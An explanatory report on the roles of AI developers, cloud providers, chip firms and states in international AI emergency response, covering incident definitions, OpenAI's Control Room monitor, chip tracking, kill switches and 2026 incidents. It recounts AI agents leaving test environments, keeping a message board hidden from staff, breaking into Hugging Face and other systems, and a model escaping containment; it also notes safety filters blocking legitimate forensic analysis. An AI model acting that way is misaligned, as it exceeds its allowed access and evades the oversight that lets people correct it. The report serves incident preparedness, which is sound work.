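# The role of AI developers, cloud providers and chip firms in international AI emergency response

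## What is an AI emergency, and what does responding to one involve?

An AI emergency is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or threatens serious harm faster, or more widely, than one organisation or country can handle alone. The term has no agreed legal definition. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* proposes a similar definition but includes events in which people only suspect that AI played a part. Including them is sensible because nobody may know the cause in the first hours of a crisis, and officials who wait for proof will respond late.

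Private companies hold much of the evidence about an AI emergency and control many of the ways to shut AI systems down. Developers train AI models. Cloud providers rent out the computers that those models train and run on, and chip firms design or make the processors inside the computers. Governments have the legal authority and the diplomatic channels. People who plan for AI emergencies therefore disagree about whether states can run international crisis coordination alone or must include the firms.

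Three cases show the range of events that planners have in mind. None of them was a full AI emergency.

In 2026 the developer Anthropic was testing an AI agent, a system that acts by itself to pursue a goal, by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the agent found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. The harm was trivial, but an agent that acted on a live payment system or power grid by mistake could do much more harm.

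People can also use a working model for hostile purposes. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Chinese-linked, state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

The last case did not involve AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* uses the outage as a model of what happens when a service on which many others depend fails. A widely used AI model could become such a service.

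### When the AI is the source of the trouble

The visa applications now have an official category, the "SI control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines the term and sets out ten voluntary practices for firms that train and test advanced agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), all US agencies, published it in October 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", which is the US administration's current term for advanced AI in general and does not mean AI beyond human ability.

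Under this definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects no one outside the firm. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

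The word "uninstructed" excludes actions instructed by an attacker as well as those instructed by the operator. If someone hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. The espionage campaign is therefore not a control incident, although it was far more serious than the visa forms case.

US law and NIST's standards already define a cybersecurity incident, roughly as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks security rules. The agencies distinguish this, where a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, where the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone directing it to. But an agent can also move machinery,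 contact outsiders or make payments without permission and without compromising any computer.

A company that hackers have stolen from usually wants help, but one whose own AI agent has ended up in someone else's system may owe the system's owner an explanation, and its lawyers may prefer that it say nothing.

The October category covers only some AI incidents. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed a broader split between attacks on AI, such as model theft or the poisoning of training data, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. The espionage campaign and the visa forms both belong to the second group. Loss of control is the most extreme kind of incident, and Anthropic's test agent came nowhere near it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), reserves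 the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different activities, but people often use the terms interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit of leading AI firms, gives the clearest account of the difference in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published on 12 May 2026. The FMF presented the same scheme at the NIST workshop two days later.

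| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware, so that they can oversee safety and security | Containing the incident and repairing the damage |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several directions at once | One way, usually from firm to authority | Depends on the case |
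| Actors | Firms, researchers, governments | Firms that notify; regulators and oversight bodies that receive | The affected firm's own teams and other affected parties |

The visa forms incident illustrates the columns. Anthropic was reporting when it told the government what its agent had done. It would have been sharing if it had also explained to rival developers how a broken practice page sent the agent to the live one, so that they could check their own tests. Stopping the agent and dealing with the 20 stray applications counts as response.

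Confusing information-sharing, reporting and response causes practical problems. If telling peers about a weakness triggers a legal duty to report it, firms will share fewer weaknesses. If the law sets a reporting deadline too short for firms to find the cause of an incident, regulators will receive guesses. The Frontier Model Forum warns against both, and against assuming that a duty to report creates an ability to respond. A ministry can receive a complete, accurate report overnight and have no one on duty who knows how to act on it.

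The Forum represents the firms that would carry the duties, which may influence its preference for narrow reporting rules and voluntary channels for near-misses. Gomez and colleagues agree with the Forum on the facts and on what the terms mean, but they argue that reporting should be compulsory because early signs of danger are visible almost entirely to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them.

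Beyond defining response, the Forum describes it as led primarily by the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams, with government agencies joining in serious cases. That may be a fair description of an incident inside one company, but people dispute whether it should apply to an emergency that crosses borders.

### The steps of a response

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests a test for any government. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Who would detect this, which agency would be responsible for responding, and what legal powers would that agency need to stop the model?

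Someone must first detect that something is wrong. The developer might see a large, unexplained transfer of data, or the cloud provider might notice a strange new customer. Then someone has to establish the cause. A stolen model and a model that has copied itself may leave similar traces at first, but they call for different measures. Meanwhile, the likely targets need a warning, and so do other cloud providers, because the model may be on their machines too.

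In an AI emergency, containment means stopping the threat from spreading by suspending accounts, cutting network connections or switching machines off. Gruetzemacher distinguishes this from removing the threat. A contained system may have left dormant copies elsewhere, and if responders lift the restrictions before finding them, the threat could spread again. Containment also gets harder with delay. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that it may fail altogether if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A developer can also do little to shut down an open-weight model, since anyone can download its parameters and run it outside the developer's control.

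Responders must preserve evidence throughout, which can conflict with containment because shutting down a machine in a hurry may destroy the record of what was running on it. The US agencies' October practices, as Hoefer summarises them, call for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did. Recovery then involves restoring damaged services and, for the developer, checking and strengthening the containment before any agent runs again. The last step is a review of the root cause, with a written report that others can learn from.

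Little in this sequence is specific to AI. Gruetzemacher compares the steps that AI researchers have proposed with NIST's older cycle for computer security (preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; post-incident activity) and finds that they align closely. Experienced security teams would recognise most of the work, but they would be less used to defending against their own employer's product, or against an adversary that may act faster than people can decide how to respond.

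The steps are also mostly untested. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports on a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of AI companies and government AI safety institutes. Participants heard that many organisations had response plans but had seldom tested them in realistic exercises, and that staff might not have trained on them. The discussion did not aim at consensus, so this is informed opinion rather than a survey.

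### What makes an incident international

Participants in the same meeting pointed out that a model developed by a firm in one country and run on infrastructure in a second can cause harm in a third. The third country's government may then have no legal power over the developer or the infrastructure provider.

However, many incidents cross a border in some trivial way, and governments cannot convene over each one. Gomez and colleagues sort them with eight criteria, applied in sequence. The first steps are to check whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls outside the rules, as military uses often do. Certain events then go straight to international coordination, even before anyone is harmed: a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's parameters, or a developer's loss of control. This idea comes from the World Health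 Organization, whose rules require countries to notify it of any case of smallpox. For other events, the remaining criteria are whether there is a pattern of related incidents, the type and severity of harm, whether containment needs more than one country, whether the damage is irreversible, and whether a near-miss has exposed a flaw that others share.

Each incident is assigned one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" that no international response is necessary. The team tried the scheme on ten incidents and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards. The espionage campaign qualified for immediate escalation. A coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work received an alert. The test shows that incidents can be sorted this way, but with only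 ten cases, all sorted by the scheme's own designers, it cannot show that the scheme would work under pressure.

No one is responsible for deciding when an AI incident calls for an emergency response, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger one.

A threshold would be of little use without people ready to respond when it is crossed. An operational network is a standing group of technical teams in different organisations that can reach each other at any hour and act together on an incident. Computer security has had such networks for decades. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws on nuclear safety, pandemic planning and cybersecurity to identify three parts of standing coordination: a prior commitment to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and a permanent place to compare what each party sees.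 A mailing list for research findings has none of these, and a hotline between two presidents has at most one. A March 2026 report from Chatham House, the London policy institute, points to the channels between technical experts during the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, and notes that institutions can activate their own protocols without waiting for states to agree.

### Three answers to the question of who coordinates

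One answer is that states should run the response, while firms supply information and carry out orders. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its state-led emergency system, which has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), to advanced AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that, before the September 2026 summit of Presidents Trump and Xi, US officials announced plans for an incident line between states on AI risk. State-led response is attractive because only governments have the authority to speak for the people at risk and to compel companies to act. Yet even a state-led response may begin with a firm. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency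 then coordinates emergency containment.

Another answer is that firms should handle emergencies mainly among themselves and bring in governments when they need help. The firms have the logs and the engineers, and they can act without instructions from diplomats. The objection is that they would be judging their own failures, and a company may hesitate to warn the world about its own product.

The remaining answer is a joint arrangement in which firms and governments exchange information beforehand and work on the incident together. Mengesha and colleagues lean this way. They want governments to build their own capacity alongside standing networks of trust with AI labs and vendors. Their pilot study rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries proved useful under nearly every strategy they tried,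 but mobilising institutions was rated decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models. They also judged governments less ready to use capabilities that act on private AI infrastructure. They treat these numbers as tentative because no capability had more than two ratings. If the pattern is right, governments are better prepared to convene a response than to take the step that ends the emergency. In that case, the dispute is about whether a legal order to a firm would get that step done in time.

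## What can AI developers, cloud providers and chip firms do that governments cannot?

Before a government can order a firm to stop an AI agent, someone has to know that the agent is misbehaving, whose machines it runs on and which job or account it belongs to. Firms usually have this information, but they differ in what they can do with it. A developer may be able to stop a model on its own servers in under a minute. A cloud provider can cut off a customer but often cannot tell what the customer is doing. A chip firm can currently do little during an emergency.

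### Developers

A developer that runs its own model can see more of what the model does than any outsider can. Its servers can log the prompts, the answers and the tools an agent used. Many current models also reason in writing before they act, and the developer can read that reasoning. The developer holds the weights (the parameters that training produced) and decides who gets an account. It also employs the people who trained the model, who are most likely to understand the logs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

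Governments see much less than these firms do, especially of models that a developer has not released. No US federal rule requires firms to report unreleased models or incidents involving them, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Some states have their own rules, but the developer may still be the only party able to raise the alarm, and it can fail to do so. Before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they had spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that staff did not know about, Fortune (2026) reported.

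OpenAI has published an unusually exact figure for how fast a developer can stop a model. Its *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or, when the risk is high enough, send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI wants to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the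 software refuses every request until the system is back.

The figure covers research work, namely training runs, tests and data processing. It does not measure how long OpenAI would need to take ChatGPT offline. The company says its public services run on a more centralised architecture and already have their own means of withdrawing a model.

The 35 seconds also start only once a person or monitor has decided to act. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand only two and a half hours later. If Control Room had been in place and worked as OpenAI describes,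 it could have stopped the model in under 20 minutes, with nearly all of that time spent noticing the problem.

Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done. A program that an agent has started on someone else's server can keep running without the model, and any files the agent has copied will remain. The developer has no right to go into that server and clean it. The developer may also never see the prompts of customers who use its model through a cloud provider's platform, because the provider keeps those prompts.

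Researchers who study loss of control mostly ask developers to prepare. Somani and colleagues, whose work RAND published, want developers to have rapid, flexible containment measures and clear protocols for raising an alarm, and to train on those protocols regularly. They consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection essential but say they may not be enough. The September failure supports their case for exercises, since a drill might have found the broken shutdown first. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on an earlier stage and recommends limiting where firms deploy a system, what tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. A developer or its customer can set these limits today without new research, and doing so reduces how much would have to be stopped if something went wrong.

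### Cloud providers

Cloud providers rent computers to developers, to the developers' customers and to anyone who wants to run an open-weight model, so they have records about people whom no developer knows. A provider can see who opened an account, how they pay, how many processors they use, where and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can often tell from such data whether a customer is training a large model, without reading anything the customer has stored.

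Contracts, privacy law and encryption all limit a cloud provider's ability to read its customers' data, and customers such as banks would leave a provider that looked through their files. From outside, a stolen AI model in use may look much like a hospital's image-analysis system, since both keep a set of processors busy around the clock.

An episode from 2025 gives some idea of how a provider works within these limits. In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said that it investigated without opening the customer's content. It reviewed its own business records, including those on the customer's use of storage and AI services, and in late September it disabled some of the unit's services. This was not an AI emergency and did not require a response within minutes. Still, Microsoft found enough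 in its own records to act on, and the decision took about seven weeks even though switching off a service is quick.

A cloud provider's most useful power in an emergency may be its ability, which developers lack, to disconnect a rented machine from the network while leaving it running, or to copy its disk before shutting it down. This makes it easier to contain an incident without destroying evidence. A provider can also stop a developer's model by cutting off the computers the developer rents, even if the developer's own software has failed. This is a drastic step, because every customer the developer serves from those computers would lose service at once.

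If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, its developer would know how large its files are, how it behaves and perhaps which credentials it took, but could not switch off a copy running under someone else's account. The cloud provider could do that in moments once it knew which account to look for. The developer would therefore need to share what it knows with every provider the model had spread to, in whatever countries they operate. A government could relay the details, but it would have to get them from the developer first.

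Suspending a customer's account can disrupt legitimate services and may not stop the harmful activity. The same account may also run a hospital's booking system. An attacker may have rented the machines under a false name, and a suspended customer can open an account elsewhere. Large providers can put experienced security staff on the problem at night, but smaller ones may have nobody to answer the phone.

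Cloud providers also overlap with AI developers and chip firms. Google and Amazon each train models, rent out computers and design their own AI processors. In an emergency that involved only Google's systems, Google could in principle fill all three roles without contacting anyone outside the company.

### Chip firms

Chip firms currently have two tools that could help in an emergency, though both are slow. Their sales records show who bought advanced processors and how many, which can help investigators find a data centre large enough to run a given model. The firms can also issue updates to firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip. An update might fix a weakness that an attacker is exploiting, but the chip's owner normally decides whether and when to install it.

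Chips can also end up in places that sales records don't show. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with export rules. Lawmakers worry about intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and about Chinese companies that use restricted chips remotely without owning them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a senator's question about a buyer in Singapore among the hearing's main topics. Emergency responders would also need to know where the chips are and who is using them.

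Nvidia has begun to collect better information. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States (newer firms that specialise in renting out AI processors) must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which, as Faisal describes it, would require the Commerce Department to make sure that exported advanced AI chips can be traced, through either location tracking or inventory checks. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills, on sales of chips and of chip-making machines, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chair of the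 Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 4 December, none of the three bills was law.

The Chip Security Act leaves open how a chip's location would be verified. The evidence could come from site inspections, written assurances by the company that holds the chip, or "pings", signals that the chip answers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. She claims no legal expertise, but her main complaint is easy to check against the text, which allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. A smuggler who knows the date can prepare.

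A common design for pings relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. The signal has to travel there and back, so the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of the signal. In optical fibre that speed is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server, and several servers can narrow the area. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a poor connection can also cause a delay. The check can confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but a missing reply only gives investigators a reason to inspect in person.

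Industry has objected, though not consistently. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a different answer given in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him that the company could of course do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia now makes foreign customers run tracking software, so it would have trouble arguing that tracking in general cannot work.

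Remote disabling is a more radical idea, and Nvidia firmly opposes it. The company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that its processors have no kill switches and should have none, because a built-in way to disable them would help hackers and hostile states. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view, since foreign buyers would not want chips that Washington could turn off, but the security argument is sound. Whoever gained control of such a switch could shut down hospitals and banks as easily as a dangerous model, and some of the AI systems that planners worry about are good at breaking into computers. The requirement that Rehman quotes, for a mechanism to verify whether someone has diverted a chip illegally, would not oblige anyone to install an off switch.

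Location data would therefore help to prepare for an emergency more than to end one. It shows where a chip is, but not which model is running on it or who is using it. China is also unlikely to welcome the same tracking system as a tool for joint crisis response. Congress wrote these bills to keep chips from China, and Beijing denounced them in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

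### When one firm's off switch is not enough

Some incidents could become too large for any single firm to handle. Gruetzemacher has tried to match measures to the size of an incident. In his scheme, the point at which the state takes over from firms depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to contain it.

If the system is not resisting, he calls the loss of control accidental. For example, many agents might trade with each other too fast for people to follow and exhaust a shared resource. He recommends circuit breakers for such cases. These are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too far. If the system does resist, he expects it to adapt to each measure, so he wants a planned series of increasingly severe steps, with people authorising each one.

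A firm could take the mildest emergency measures itself, by monitoring more closely, isolating particular systems or using a kill switch. The next level includes emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, closing parts of a national network, and cutting off computing power on a large scale. The most severe level includes turning off power supplies and factories, and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. AI firms are a small part of the response at that level. Electricity companies and network operators matter more, and they would need a government's instruction.

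Gruetzemacher argues that circuit breakers could be installed now with little political difficulty, while the severe measures need authorisation at the national security level. He also recommends making society better able to withstand a shutdown, for instance with reserves of food and medicine, partly because leaders will hesitate to order one if they expect it to kill people. The scheme is conceptual and leaves out detection and diplomacy, which would take up much of the first day of a real emergency. Automatic cut-offs will also sometimes trigger by mistake and interrupt service to paying customers, so firms have good reason to dislike them.

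### What only states can do

A firm can mostly act only on its own systems and through its contracts. A cloud provider can close the account of a customer who runs a dangerous model, but if the customer has its own machines in a warehouse, only the police can get a warrant and go in. States can also force a reluctant company to hand over its logs and arrest someone who stole a model. A US bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

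Intelligence agencies can also collect information that no firm could lawfully seek. A developer that sees strange activity from a block of foreign IP addresses may suspect a hostile state, while an agency may have intercepted the communications of the people responsible. Those intercepts could help establish early on whether a foreign service stole a model or the model copied itself.

Governments can also speak for a country. Suppose American responders need to cut off a set of machines in Asia that are attacking a power grid. The government there may mistake the interruption for an attack unless someone with authority explains it, and an engineer at a cloud company lacks that authority. Gruetzemacher expects that containing an AI system that has established itself around the world would require either coordination among states or violating some country's sovereignty. Firms have no standing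 to make agreements on behalf of states, and they would be committing crimes if they tried to violate a country's sovereignty themselves.

The hardest decisions concern harm to people who have nothing to do with the incident. Shutting down a regional network might stop a runaway AI system but also cut off ambulance services. A company that did this on its own could face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, and its managers were not elected to make such a choice. A government can take responsibility, compensate people who are harmed, and protect firms from liability when they follow its orders.

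Some states have started to add AI to the procedures they already use for such decisions. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes how China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But listing a danger does not give officials a way to inspect a model's internals. A state could build that ability by placing its own engineers in firms or by running large AI systems itself, but engineers placed in firms would still be using the firms' equipment.

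### Where the firms cannot reach

Most of what a developer can do depends on the model being closed, meaning that it stays on machines the developer controls. Once people have downloaded the weights of an open-weight model, the developer cannot revoke them, has no logs of what users do and usually does not know who they are. Somani and colleagues note that people can also modify open models with little oversight, which makes early warning harder.

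How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The shorter the lag, the sooner a dangerous ability that only closed models have today could become available for anyone to download. After that, no developer could withdraw it. Before then, the closed model's developer learns of the ability early and can tell governments and other firms about it, so that they can repair the most exposed systems first.

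A cloud provider can still act when someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines, but not when the model runs on privately owned hardware. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, find this more worrying than the Hugging Face hack. There is no account to suspend, and the owner of an infected computer may not know that it is infected. The response would fall to security firms, software makers, network operators and the teams that protect the victims. Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reports should come from the whole chain of firms that deploy AI, since the original developer will often have nothing to report.

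Small machines cannot run the largest open models, however, which need expensive servers, and running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. An emergency that depends on scale is so more likely to involve a cloud provider, or at least a buyer in a chip firm's records. But a worm that runs on the computers it infects does not need any one owner to have that much hardware.

Firms in uncooperative countries pose a different problem, because they can stop a harmful system but the affected government cannot force them to. If a Chinese provider hosts a system that is attacking European hospitals, the provider could suspend it within minutes, but European officials cannot compel it to and Beijing may refuse to. A Brazilian ministry might have the same problem with a Californian developer that does not return its calls. In both cases, diplomats may be able to help, and so may an engineer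 who knows someone at the other company. Network operators closer to the victims can block some of the traffic, but the system would keep running.

The claim that AI firms are indispensable therefore holds for emergencies in which a closed model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents. This large class covers the most capable models, including the unreleased ones that governments know least about. The claim is weaker for a downloaded model on rented machines, where the cloud provider has a role but the developer can only advise. If a downloaded model runs on private hardware, the firms best placed to help may not be AI firms.

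### Functions by actor

| Function | Developer | Cloud provider | Chip firm | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See what a model is doing | Yes, on its own servers; no for downloaded copies | Indirectly, from workloads and traffic | No | Through firms, warrants or intelligence |
| Find out who is responsible | Account details | Customer identity and payments | First buyer of the chips | Can compel records, search and arrest |
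| Stop a model | Within 35 seconds of a decision in OpenAI's research systems; impossible for downloaded copies | Can suspend accounts and disconnect machines | No present means; remote disabling is only an idea | Can order firms to act and seize machines within its territory |
| Preserve evidence | Logs, and staff who understand them | Copies of disks; billing and traffic records | Sales records | Can forbid firms to delete records |
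| Locate hardware | Only its own and what it rents | Its own data centres | Partly; the Chip Security Act would extend this | Inspections, customs and intelligence |
| Act in another country | On its own accounts | On its own machines, subject to local law | Through contracts with buyers | By agreement with the other state, or in breach of its sovereignty |
| Authorise harm to third parties | No | No | No | Yes, within its own law |

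## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about who finds out and who is told?

Firms can use their logs and off switches only if someone notices a problem and tells the people who need to act. Three incidents in 2026 show how long this can take. In each, a US developer was running an AI agent for its own research or testing, and the agent acted on another organisation's systems in a way the developer had not intended. The other organisations were an AI company, an Australian government agency and a city police department.

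### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI published a long technical report on the incident on 26 August.

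OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents taking the same kind of test that later led to the breach, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The people deciding whether to resume testing therefore lacked a warning that others in the company had.

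The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July and stayed until 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security signals. The company removed the intruders, reported the breach to law enforcement and announced it publicly on 16 July. It said that it did not know which AI model was behind the attack, but that the attackers' software appeared to build on a security research tool.

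OpenAI saw the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. In hindsight, the mention of a security-research tool was a reason for OpenAI to check its own tests. But many people use such tools, and OpenAI had not yet connected its earlier trouble with anything outside the company.

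At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (keys that give access to accounts and systems) among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in to its systems. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account while investigating. This was how OpenAI learned that its models were probably responsible for the break-in.

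Linking OpenAI's agents to the breach at Hugging Face required records from both companies. Hugging Face could see what the intruders had done on its systems, but an OpenAI address in its logs was not proof, since attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines. OpenAI knew which agents had held the stolen keys, but until it contacted Hugging Face it could not tell whether anyone had used those keys in the breach Hugging Face had announced. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the address. If Hugging Face had it by 17 July, a fuller conversation between the two security teams that day might have revealed the link three days earlier. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they broke further into its own systems on 19 July.

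OpenAI told the public about the breach on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took longer to stop the model everywhere. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main model and closely related models, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July staff found one more version still running, which outsiders could not have known about, and shut it down.

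### Other companies and the authorities

The agents also affected other companies. On 6 July, a day after responders discovered the agents' activity, OpenAI reported a flaw in the software behind the internal service to its maker, JFrog. It later reported further flaws and worked with JFrog to test the repairs. The agents had also broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure. OpenAI does not say when it contacted Modal or the firm whose service the agents used to store files, which it calls only "Organization 1".

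OpenAI's quick report to JFrog followed the software industry's long-standing custom of privately telling a product's maker about a flaw so that the maker can issue a fix. There is no equally settled custom for telling a company that your AI agent has been using its customers' accounts.

Much less is known about what OpenAI told governments. The earliest known notice came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had gone to law enforcement by 16 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that the FBI had received an alert before OpenAI noticed anything. On 23 July, the FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). OpenAI's technical report gives no date on which the company notified any US or European authority.

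In September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a different case, in which agents had hijacked a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It is also unclear whether the Commission received a report about Hugging Face.

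Some US officials had to ask for information. Otto (2026) reported for CyberScoop that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

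Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published advice on the incident on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. Nobody in the Australian government knew at the time that another OpenAI agent had broken into one of the government's portals five weeks earlier.

### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face had to reconstruct what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It used AI agents for the analysis and first tried leading commercial models through their providers' online services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

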